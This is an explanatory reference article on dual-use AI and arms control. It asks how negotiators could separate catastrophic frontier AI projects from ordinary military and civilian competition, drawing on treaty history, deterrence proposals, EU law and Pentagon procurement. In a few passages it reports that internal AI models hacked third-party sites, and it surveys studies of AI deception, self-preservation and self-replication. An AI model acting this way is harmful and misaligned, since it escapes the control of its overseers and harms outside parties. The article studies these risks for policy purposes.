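# Dual Use and the Problem of Separating Frontier AI Risk from Ordinary AI Competition

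## What the dividing line is meant to separate

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes, or both helpful and harmful ones. A rocket, for example, can carry a satellite or a warhead. Artificial intelligence is unusually dual-use because a single model can draft contracts for an office, sort satellite pictures for an army, and help with research that its own developers may be unable to control. Governments that want to restrain the dangerous research without restricting the other uses need a boundary between the two.

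The United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades and still cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear escalation, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and limit chemical and biological ones. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* identifies the safety of the most advanced AI as today's counterpart to those issues. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* expects the powers to keep competing over chips, capital and capability, and to cooperate only on the few outcomes that would be catastrophic for all of them. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* likewise holds that Washington can work with China on catastrophic risk while still competing vigorously. Such cooperation requires a way to tell which AI projects belong to the competition and which to the shared danger. It is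 much less obvious what negotiators would count for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, where they could count missiles.

### One model, many uses

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, whereas older software did one job. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. As that level rises, today's frontier model will become an ordinary one without changing.

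Developers build these models in stages, and the most expensive stage comes before anyone has to commit to a use, which explains much of the dual-use problem. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge and no particular use. Developers then adapt it, for instance by training it further on a large collection of radiological images. A hospital model made this way differs little, except in the choice of images, from one that a defence ministry has trained further on reconnaissance photographs.

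Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task. For most of the past decade, better models came mainly from larger training runs. But Bengio and colleagues report that more of the recent gains have come from refining models after pre-training and from letting them compute for longer before they answer. Training and inference use the same kinds of chips.

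### Losing control of a system

Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer correct or stop them. Definitions differ on borderline cases, which matters when drawing a boundary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to AI, compares two. Bengio's report requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI uses a less demanding definition, in which loss of control means humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

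In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites, the Center for American Progress reports. The companies paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. The hacking was arguably a loss of control under the European wording, since nobody was reliably directing the models when they broke in, but it was not one under Bengio's, because the developers could evidently still stop the work.

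Nobody knows how likely the severe version is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system copying itself to new machines). They graded how well each study measured what it set out to measure, and rated the evidence as a whole "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. The studies found some evidence of most of the properties, but in artificial settings, and none scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The systems reviewed date from mid-2025 or earlier. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because AI agents could not yet work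 alone for long enough. The July incidents came after that judgement and make it harder to rely on.

According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would need three things to produce the outcome: the capability, a tendency to use it against people's intentions, and enough access and permission to do damage. This makes the risk hard for a rival government to judge, because it cannot directly observe the system's abilities or tendencies and may know little about its permissions.

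### Two fears

States have two different reasons to want restraint, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives both as possible motives for sabotaging a rival's AI work. The rival might gain a strategic advantage, or it might build a misaligned system, one that acts on goals its makers did not intend, and the damage might reach everyone.

The dividing line is meant to separate the fear that a rival's AI project will succeed and make the rival more powerful from the fear that a project will go wrong and cause a catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the United States and China as each viewing AI as critical to the contest for supremacy, and therefore racing to build the most powerful and potentially dangerous systems first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop new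 weapons quickly enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Fear of catastrophe gives even the leader in the race a reason to hold back, since the accident may happen in the leader's own laboratory. This fear helped put AI at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 meeting of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

A dividing line that addresses the fear of a rival becoming dominant may not address the fear of losing control of AI, and vice versa. A perfectly obedient AI that finds enemy submarines would alarm a rival worried about the balance of power, but it poses no loss-of-control problem. An agreement that leaves military competition in place has to tolerate such a system, but it can single out work that also endangers whoever does it. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated AI research is work of this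 kind, because it is the most plausible route to dominance and also a plausible route to losing control. If they are right, both sides have a reason to forgo it, although it is also what each would most like to have.

### How good the line has to be

A small model helps here. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and it covers a single state deciding whether to restrain itself alone. Let *p* be the fall in the probability of catastrophe that its restraint would bring, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happened, and *a* the advantage the state would give up if it had to stop ordinary AI work along with the dangerous kind. Let *s* be the share of that advantage it keeps because the line leaves ordinary work alone. *L* and *a* are in the same units. The state restrains itself if

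*pL* > *a*(1 − *s*), or equivalently *s* > 1 − *pL*/*a*.

If *p* = 0.02, *L* = 100 and *a* = 5, restraint is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2. With no line, *s* = 0 and restraint means giving up the whole advantage of 5, so the state carries on. It gives up less than 2 only if it keeps more than 60% of the advantage (*s* > 0.6).

The answer depends heavily on *p*. A government that puts *p* at 0.01 needs *s* above 0.8, while one that puts it at 0.04 needs *s* above only 0.2. Above a *p* of 0.05, the state would hold back even if it lost every ordinary benefit. So the quality of the line matters most to governments in the middle, which take the danger seriously but would not give up every ordinary benefit to avoid it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, makes much the same comparison without numbers. It weighs the chance that an American race towards AGI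 (AI that equals people at nearly all cognitive tasks) wipes out humanity against the fear of permanent Chinese technological dominance, and it opposes racing.

Dual use lowers *s*. If the dangerous project runs on the same chips as the office software and the army's image analysis, a rule strict enough to stop the project will also restrict some of those other uses. Suppose the state loses half of its ordinary advantage as a result. Then *s* is 0.5, restraint means a loss of 2.5, and the state declines. How far *s* falls depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely the technology is used across armies and economies (integration).

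Loosening the rule works less well than one might hope, because *s* and *p* are connected. Suppose the negotiators relax the line until the state keeps 80% of its advantage, but this also halves the risk reduction. The state now gives up only 1 by exercising restraint, but *p* falls to 0.01, so the benefit is also 1 and the state has no reason to exercise it. Raising *s* without lowering *p* requires a more accurate line, which dual use makes hard to draw.

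The model's largest omission is the rival's response. If the rival uses the pause to catch up, its laboratory may cause the catastrophe instead, so *p* shrinks while *a* grows. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes companies with this problem, which want, or claim to want, to slow down but cannot because others would overtake them. If the rival holds back too, *p* grows and *a* shrinks. If *a* fell from 5 to 2.5 with *p* unchanged, the state would need to keep only a fifth of its advantage. A mutual agreement can therefore tolerate a cruder dividing line than a state acting alone could, provided each side can verify the other's compliance.

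The model also assumes that a government knows *p*, when two governments' estimates might differ by a factor of ten. It treats the state as one decision-maker, although private companies do much of the AI development. And it weighs outcomes by their average value, which frightened leaders may not do.

### What the line would be for

One use of the dividing line is to set a treaty limit. Finke considers an agreement between the NATO states and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model and raises the cap once certain conditions hold. The parties would have to interpret the cap the same way and trust each other's evidence about it, while rival companies looked for ways around it.

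A domestic rule is easier, because a government can demand documents from its own companies. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 already counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report, and the EU's Code of Practice lists it as a systemic risk. The same work found no common definition of loss of control precise enough to act on. A regulator can work with a somewhat vague definition because it can ask the company for more information, which a foreign government usually cannot do.

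The most demanding use of the dividing line is to support a deterrent threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would threaten to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, before it succeeded. It could do so by covertly spoiling training runs, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The scheme depends on recognising a destabilising project. A threat changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival expects to be attacked when it runs such a project and left alone when it does not. If it expects attacks on harmless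 work too, it gains no safety by holding back. A threatening state that cannot tell the difference may also strike an ordinary data centre and start a needless conflict, or miss the project it feared.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation of AI with full autonomy, rather than people doing research with AI help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that a red line has to be impossible to bypass, possible to monitor and possible to communicate, and that this one struggles on all three counts. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can creep towards the line without any single step that would justify an attack. A model built to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended it. *Superintelligence Strategy*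 proposes using the threat of sabotage to win inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat depends on a line that nobody can monitor without the inspections. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the attack itself is a clear red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the related worry that states may not see each other's progress well enough.

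Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise lines in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find the exact threshold. They have a point about precision, but the example makes their case look stronger than it is. Everyone can see a national blackout once it happens, while the first weeks of automated research inside a data centre might not be visible. A state that deliberately leaves its threshold vague may still need to know roughly how close its rival has come to it.

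### Four tests

Finke judges the conditions for relaxing a compute cap by their accuracy, their verifiability, the sovereignty they leave to states and their precedent in earlier treaties. The line itself calls for a slightly different set, which applies whether it serves a treaty, a domestic rule or a threat:

1. The line must separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones. It can fail by missing a dangerous project or by catching a harmless one. Most proposals measure a stand-in for the danger, such as computing power, and Finke regards a limit that captures the danger without a stand-in as an unsolved problem.
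2. A rival must be able to observe which side of the line a project is on. This often conflicts with accuracy, because chips and buildings are easier to check than what a model can do.
3. The line must cost little in legitimate use, military and commercial use included. In the model above, this is what keeps *s* high.
4. The line must stay valid over time. Finke expects AI to go on improving under a fixed compute cap, through better training data and better algorithms, so a number that marks the danger when governments sign may sit well above it a few years later.

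## Why dual use makes limits hard to agree

Negotiators had trouble telling dangerous equipment from harmless equipment long before AI. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, governments hoped to ban the weapons that served aggression and keep the rest, but they argued over which weapons were for attack and which were for defence. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why this distinction matters. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, which is the security dilemma. If the weapons that protect a country are useless for attacking its neighbours, the dilemma almost disappears. A peaceful state can arm without alarming anyone, an aggressor reveals its intentions by the weapons it buys, and states have an obvious treaty to sign, a ban on offensive weapons.

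The delegates disagreed about whether anyone could draw such a line. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga held that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that sensible people could still recognise clear cases on either side, even without a precise line. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. A fixed fort cannot occupy a neighbour's territory, and most governments at the conferences accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. But he also gives examples that are hard to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive.

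Jervis was comparing one kind of military equipment with another, but dual use makes it hard to tell whether equipment is military in the first place.

### Enough inspection, but not too much

If outsiders cannot tell from a distance what a factory is for, the natural remedy is to let them in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do this because inspectors also learn things unrelated to the treaty, some of which would help them win a war. In their view, fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can prove that it is complying by opening its territory.

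Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period the first state can secretly invest in arms at a cost *k*, with a chance *λ* of success. If the attempt fails, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. A deal without inspections can hold only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

Here *S* is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is how much more the cheat gets by becoming newly armed than by being caught, and *δ* is a discount factor slightly below 1. The left side is the reward for compliance that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. With the invented values *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 40, *k* = 1 and *δ* = 0.99, the deal holds if the watcher has at least a 22% chance per period of catching a failed attempt.

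Dual use lowers *τ*, because forbidden work can pass for civilian work. Suppose satellites and spies would catch only 10% of attempts. The two states now need inspections to reach 22%. But past a certain level of openness, the watching state learns so much that it would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. If the deal needs more monitoring than that level allows, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring did not expose information the watcher could exploit, a deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat. They show in their online appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm.

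Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them under construction. They never managed to limit air forces. Factories that built commercial aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, so inspectors would have had to visit them. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover that some of Britain's stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level".

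In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have avoided this problem by banning the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. Nobody would then have had to tell a lorry from an army transport, and spies might have been enough to check compliance. But the powers would have given up the entire civilian value of motor vehicles. In the simple model of restraint introduced earlier, a state would accept a very low *s* (the share of ordinary advantage it keeps) in exchange for a rule that a rival can easily check.

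### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, and every modern arms control agreement has limited something with some civilian value, so dual use alone cannot explain why some negotiations fail. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two properties of a technology determine how much its dual use makes limits harder to agree.

One is distinguishability between military and civilian use, which they grade on four features:

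- **Physical characteristics.** A warship has armour and large guns that a merchant ship lacks, while some lethal agents with peaceful uses are microscopic.
- **Development pathways.** The military and civilian versions may need different equipment and methods, or the same ones almost to the end.
- **Deployment patterns.** Armed forces may keep the technology in places, and operate it in ways, that no civilian would.
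- **Conversion speed.** The longer it takes to turn the civilian version into the military one, the more time others have to notice.

The other property, integration across armed forces and the economy, depends on the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheaper products spread more widely. An inspector checking that a civilian drone factory builds no armed drones may also learn the weak points of other military drones, which factories to bomb in a war, and how the firm designs its power systems. By contrast, an inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns much about enrichment but very little about the country's tanks.

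A treaty needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and each bit of monitoring reveals more sensitive information when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe combine the two properties into four zones.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Expected result | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology before 1970 |
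| Low | Low | Agreement possible, usually with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology |
| High | High | Agreement possible if states restrict inspections or rely on their own intelligence | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Low | High | A "dead zone", where states reject most possible agreements | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; space technology since 1970 |

### Twenty-nine episodes

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution. They identified 24, using existing lists of military technologies and the text of every arms control agreement between 1816 and 2010. Several changed character over time, so the study counts 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on distinguishability and on integration. They also looked at whether states had reached an agreement, tried and failed,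 or never tried, and whether worries about detection or disclosure had shaped the talks.

They graded 23 episodes as strongly supporting their theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as contradicting it. These results are suspiciously good, perhaps partly because the same two people graded the technologies, the outcomes and the fit between them. The histories of particular negotiations are more persuasive than the tally.

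Anti-satellite weapons have the best-documented history of the five cases in the dead zone. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit them in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with it to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to be added to the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections close enough to help might create "an unacceptable risk" to military and civilian secrets. The two governments signed missile agreements during the same period, including one in 1979 and another in 1987, so mistrust cannot be the only reason the satellite talks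 failed.

The other four cases are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, and biological technology since 1953. States considered limits on cyber weapons and drones but agreed on none. Motor vehicles are weaker evidence because Vaynman and Volpe's summary of results records only that no agreement exists, and states may never have tried to reach one.

Biological weapons are a partial exception. The Biological Weapons Convention bans them but has no procedure for verifying compliance. Armed forces made little use of biological technology, while civilian industry used it widely. Vaynman and Volpe call the case moderate support for their theory, because they consider a ban that nobody can verify badly flawed. Their reading is fair, but the case also shows that states will sometimes sign a limit in the dead zone, even when dual use prevents verification. Whether such a treaty is worth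 having depends on how much each party would gain by cheating.

The theory covers only the effect of technology, holding everything else equal, including politics. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) describes Vaynman's later argument that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible.

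### How missiles came to look different from space rockets

A technology can move from one zone to another. In the early space age, the same rockets served as weapons and launched spacecraft. According to Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix, a modified intercontinental missile put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and the original missile had entered service as a weapon only that August. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1962 that the Soviet military and space programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities".

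In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences, with no limit on space rockets. A government could stockpile space rockets and later convert them into missiles, so the plan required both sides to declare their missile and space-rocket factories, announce every launch, let observers look at the vehicle beforehand, and explain what each space rocket was for. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials privately had doubts about them too, because inspectors might learn about American warheads.

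By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles had become quite different. Space rockets had grown larger to lift heavier loads. They mostly burned liquid fuel and stood for days on well-known launch pads while crews prepared them. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so the superpowers put them in hardened silos in remote areas, and later on mobile launchers that had no use in civilian spaceflight. In the arms talks of that decade, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Engineers and war planners had separated the two kinds of rocket for their own reasons, not to make a treaty possible.

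Coe and Vaynman explain the same success differently. They argue that the later talks succeeded where the 1964 freeze had failed because spy satellites had improved enough for each side to check the other without inspections. Writing with Volpe, Vaynman objects that by 1962 American analysts had already located the main Soviet space facilities but could not tell the civilian rockets from the military ones. When analysts could tell them apart, in 1971, they pointed to physical differences between the rockets and between the launch sites. This is decent evidence that better cameras alone would not have been enough, although analysts still needed photographs of the silos. The talks probably required both better satellites and visible differences between civilian and military systems.

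A technology can also become harder to classify as military or civilian. Early satellites were easy to classify, but this changed in the 1970s as they took on more functions. Vaynman and Volpe note in their appendix that even for rockets, military production has become harder to tell from civilian production in some countries, which may eventually undo the change that made rockets easier to classify.

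### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Military AI will probably look just like civilian AI, with any signs of its purpose hidden in the code. To find them, inspectors would need access to the system's inner workings. But AI is likely to become part of so many other military and commercial systems that no state would allow this.

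That is a forecast, because AI is not one of the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied. They covered weapons and weapon platforms, and deliberately left out components, technologies that improve other weapons, support functions such as communications, and means of production. AI could fit several of these excluded categories. In the appendix, they briefly grade some of the technologies they left out. They rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put both in the dead zone. But they warn that counting such cases would probably exaggerate the effect of technology. States had little to gain from restraining each other's semiconductors, so the absence of a treaty may reflect a lack of interest.

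This caution matters for frontier AI because states might gain a great deal from mutual restraint if the danger is as serious as some governments fear. We can infer little from the history of semiconductors about what they would do in that case. It is reasonable to apply the dead-zone argument to frontier AI by analogy, but the 29 episodes do not test whether it holds there.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to place AI in this framework. "GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology. Alan Hickey, who works at OpenAI, agrees that AI is highly integrated but argues that its distinguishability varies across four stages of development and use.

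The first stage is inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. Hickey rates the distinguishability of data as low and that of algorithms as very low. A trained model fits in a fairly small file that can be copied without leaving much trace. An outsider can learn more from the smaller data sets that developers use to adapt a model than from the vast ones used in pre-training, since a collection of reconnaissance images suggests a military customer. Hickey rates computing power highest of the three, at low to medium. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and a large training run uses conspicuous amounts of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. An outsider might therefore notice that a state is training a large model, but would not know what the model was for.

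As models improve, military and civilian AI become harder to tell apart by their capabilities. Long-term planning is as useful to a company as to a military staff, so the more general a model becomes, the less anyone can infer from its abilities about its owner's intentions. Those abilities are also hard to determine. An analyst who knows a missile's type knows roughly how far it can fly, but even a model's developers have to test it to find out what it can do.

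Use cases are easier to tell apart, particularly when the model is part of a physical weapon. Hickey rates the ease of telling uses apart as high for hardware and medium for software. He gives the example of the American Aegis missile defence system, writing that Vladimir Putin supported a plan to deploy it in 2009 because it would have been of little use against Russian missiles. The limits of the hardware made it believable that the Americans were defending against Iran, as they claimed. A general model might learn to track long-range missiles as well as medium-range ones, which would make such claims less believable, but the interceptor would still have a limited range. AI also affects how well governments can observe each other. It makes convincing fakes easier to produce, but it also helps analysts sort through satellite and sensor data. Hickey does not know which effect will be larger.

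At deployment, the last stage, how easily military and civilian AI can be separated depends on how specialised military models become and how much civilian progress spills over into military strength. Hickey expresses this spillover as the ratio *y*/*x*, where a civilian improvement of *x* per cent brings a military improvement of *y* per cent. A ratio close to 1 means that the two are hard to separate. Separation is easier for drones, which need small models that can run on board and respond quickly. It is harder for weapons research, because a model that is good at civilian engineering will probably be good at military engineering too.

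In July 2024 Hickey judged the ratio low, mainly because models were not yet reliable enough for many military tasks. He expected it to rise as they improved, so his estimate is a poor guide to the ratio today. His remark that models had very little ability to do harm is also a poor guide, since it came two years before the hacking incidents of July 2026. His ranking of the stages depends less on the date, because purpose is still easiest to see in a finished weapon and hardest to see in a data set or an algorithm.

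Hickey concludes from this ranking that states would do better to limit weapon platforms than models. Limiting platforms makes sense as a way to manage the military balance, but it does much less to address loss of control, which could happen inside a developer's own data centre long before anyone fits the model to a weapon.

### Military or civilian, catastrophic or ordinary

That mismatch comes from treating two distinctions as one. Vaynman and Volpe, and for the most part Hickey, are concerned with whether a technology is in military or civilian use. An agreement on frontier risk would need to separate projects that could cause a catastrophe from those that could not. The obedient submarine-finding AI described earlier is military, but its risk of loss of control is ordinary. A private company that hands its AI research over to many AI systems may have no military customers, yet its project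 could be one of the most dangerous in the world.

Even if nobody can ever tell military AI from civilian AI, it may still be possible to tell catastrophic AI from ordinary AI. A rule against a dangerous kind of project can apply to everyone, so inspectors do not need to ask whether a ministry or a company owns it. The ban on all mechanised vehicles would have worked the same way, but it would have been ruinous because it covered every lorry and tractor, whereas a rule on frontier AI might cover only a few projects. Hickey proposes one such rule, that states forbid models that can replicate themselves. He lists it among red lines for military competition, but it would apply equally to a civilian laboratory.

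The distinction also affects what to do if the dead-zone forecast is right. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could then regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, by watching what others do with AI and responding to violations. They acknowledge that the response comes only after the damage, which may be tolerable for a cyberattack but makes the approach close to useless for an outcome that nobody can reverse.

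The catastrophic line may still be hard to see, judging by the four features that Vaynman and Volpe use for distinguishability. Physical size is the most promising, since the largest training runs need enormous data centres, but it is a weaker clue now that much of the progress comes after pre-training. The development pathways overlap heavily, as in MIRI's example of the programming model. Deployment patterns may not help much either, because from outside the building, a thousand AI agents designing their successor could look very like a thousand debugging a bank's payment system. Conversion could be quick, because the developer may only have to give an existing model a new task and wider permissions.

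Simon's reply to Madariaga still partly applies here. The line clearly separates a spam filter from a fully automated effort to build superintelligence, and a treaty can be useful even if the cases in between are disputed. The number of cases in between depends on what the negotiators choose to measure.

Integration would remain a problem even if the line were clear, because the data centres that inspectors would want to see also hold commercial secrets and perhaps military ones. In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, AI would then be in the same zone as warships and aircraft, which are easy to recognise but too widely used for states to welcome inspectors. States have reached many agreements in that zone, mostly by relying on their own intelligence or strictly limiting where inspectors could go.

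## Drawing the line by military or civilian use

The simplest boundary is between military and civilian AI. An agreement could restrict either one and leave the other alone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) sorts systems by user, counting a system as military if a state's armed forces develop, operate or use it. Others sort by purpose. The two methods classify both an army's payroll software and a private contractor's targeting software differently. Their main appeal is that neither requires measuring what a model can do or how much computing power went into it.

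### Military exclusions in existing law

Lawmakers already distinguish military from civilian use, mostly to exempt the military from rules that apply to everyone else. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, excludes systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a company. Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that member states are responsible for their own national security and that international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. These reasons concern legal authority and do not imply that military AI is safer.

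The recital also settles what happens when a system crosses the line:

| System | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Sold or used only for military purposes | No |
| Built for the military, then used for civilian purposes, even temporarily | Yes, and whoever puts it to civilian use must make sure it complies |
| Sold for both military and civilian purposes | Yes, and the provider must comply, but the armed forces' own use stays outside the Act |
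| Sold for civilian purposes, then used by the armed forces | Not to the military use |

The legal status of a general-purpose model therefore depends on who is using it. The same chatbot can be inside the law in a hospital and outside it in a barracks down the road, although the two copies are identical. This is tolerable for most of what the Act tries to do, because the harm from a biased hiring tool or a faulty medical device depends heavily on where people use it. (The Act does put extra duties on the largest general-purpose models, which it picks out mainly by training compute.)

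Even so, the boundary is unclear. The Act covers police work but not national security work, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that public security and national security are difficult to tell apart in practice. Tech Policy Press asks who decides where civilian AI ends, now that Europe's defence industry is building and deploying systems under the exemption. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but left the military exclusion unchanged.

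The United Nations also separates military from civilian AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and set up an annual dialogue between governments. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both to the non-military domain. A separate resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI from design to decommissioning and excludes the civilian domain. The panel can still study a commercial frontier model, but not its military uses. The topics of the dialogue include safe AI systems and human oversight.

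### The same models on both sides

American armed forces now buy many of their models from the companies that supply everyone else. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI under what it called a "commercial-first approach". That December the Pentagon launched its AI platform, GenAI.mil, with a military version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT would follow, and Fortune (2026) reported its arrival around the start of September, together with xAI's Grok. By then 1.7 million people in a workforce of about 3 million had used the platform. According to CDAO, users set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents in the platform's first six months.

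Much of this is presumably office work. A sergeant who summarises a procurement form with Gemini is using it as an accountant would. But the same companies also supply AI for work that most people would call military. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with seven firms, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making", the Miami Herald reported. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive had already described extensive use of the company's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis and simulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) also lists operational planning and cyber operations, and cites reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to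 capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including researchers from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had built a tool called ChatBIT from Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The group trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this because anyone could copy the model. A few days after the report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models.

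In February 2025 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that, according to a later Reuters report, ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model very widely used by civilians. This case and ChatBIT show how easily a civilian model can be converted to military use. They don't show how far Chinese forces rely on such models, because ChatBIT was a research project and Norinco's unveiling was a product launch. Outsiders know far less about Chinese practice than about GenAI.mil.

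Some military versions are different products, such as the custom models Anthropic has built for national security customers. But this does little to separate military from civilian AI, because a custom model usually starts from the same expensive pre-training as the commercial one. There is also no instrument that can tell an army's language model from a bank's, as there was for two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz recall that the missiles looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

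### When a supplier tried to hold the line

Anthropic tried to restrict by contract how the Pentagon could use Claude, and the dispute went to two courts. According to the Congressional Research Service, it began when the company asked how the Pentagon was using Claude. Officials worried that Anthropic might withhold approval for some uses, and asked it and other AI companies to permit "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei thought current models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, but he did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence.

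On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government can use to exclude a firm from defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the results so far conflict. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was listed as ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department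 of War*).

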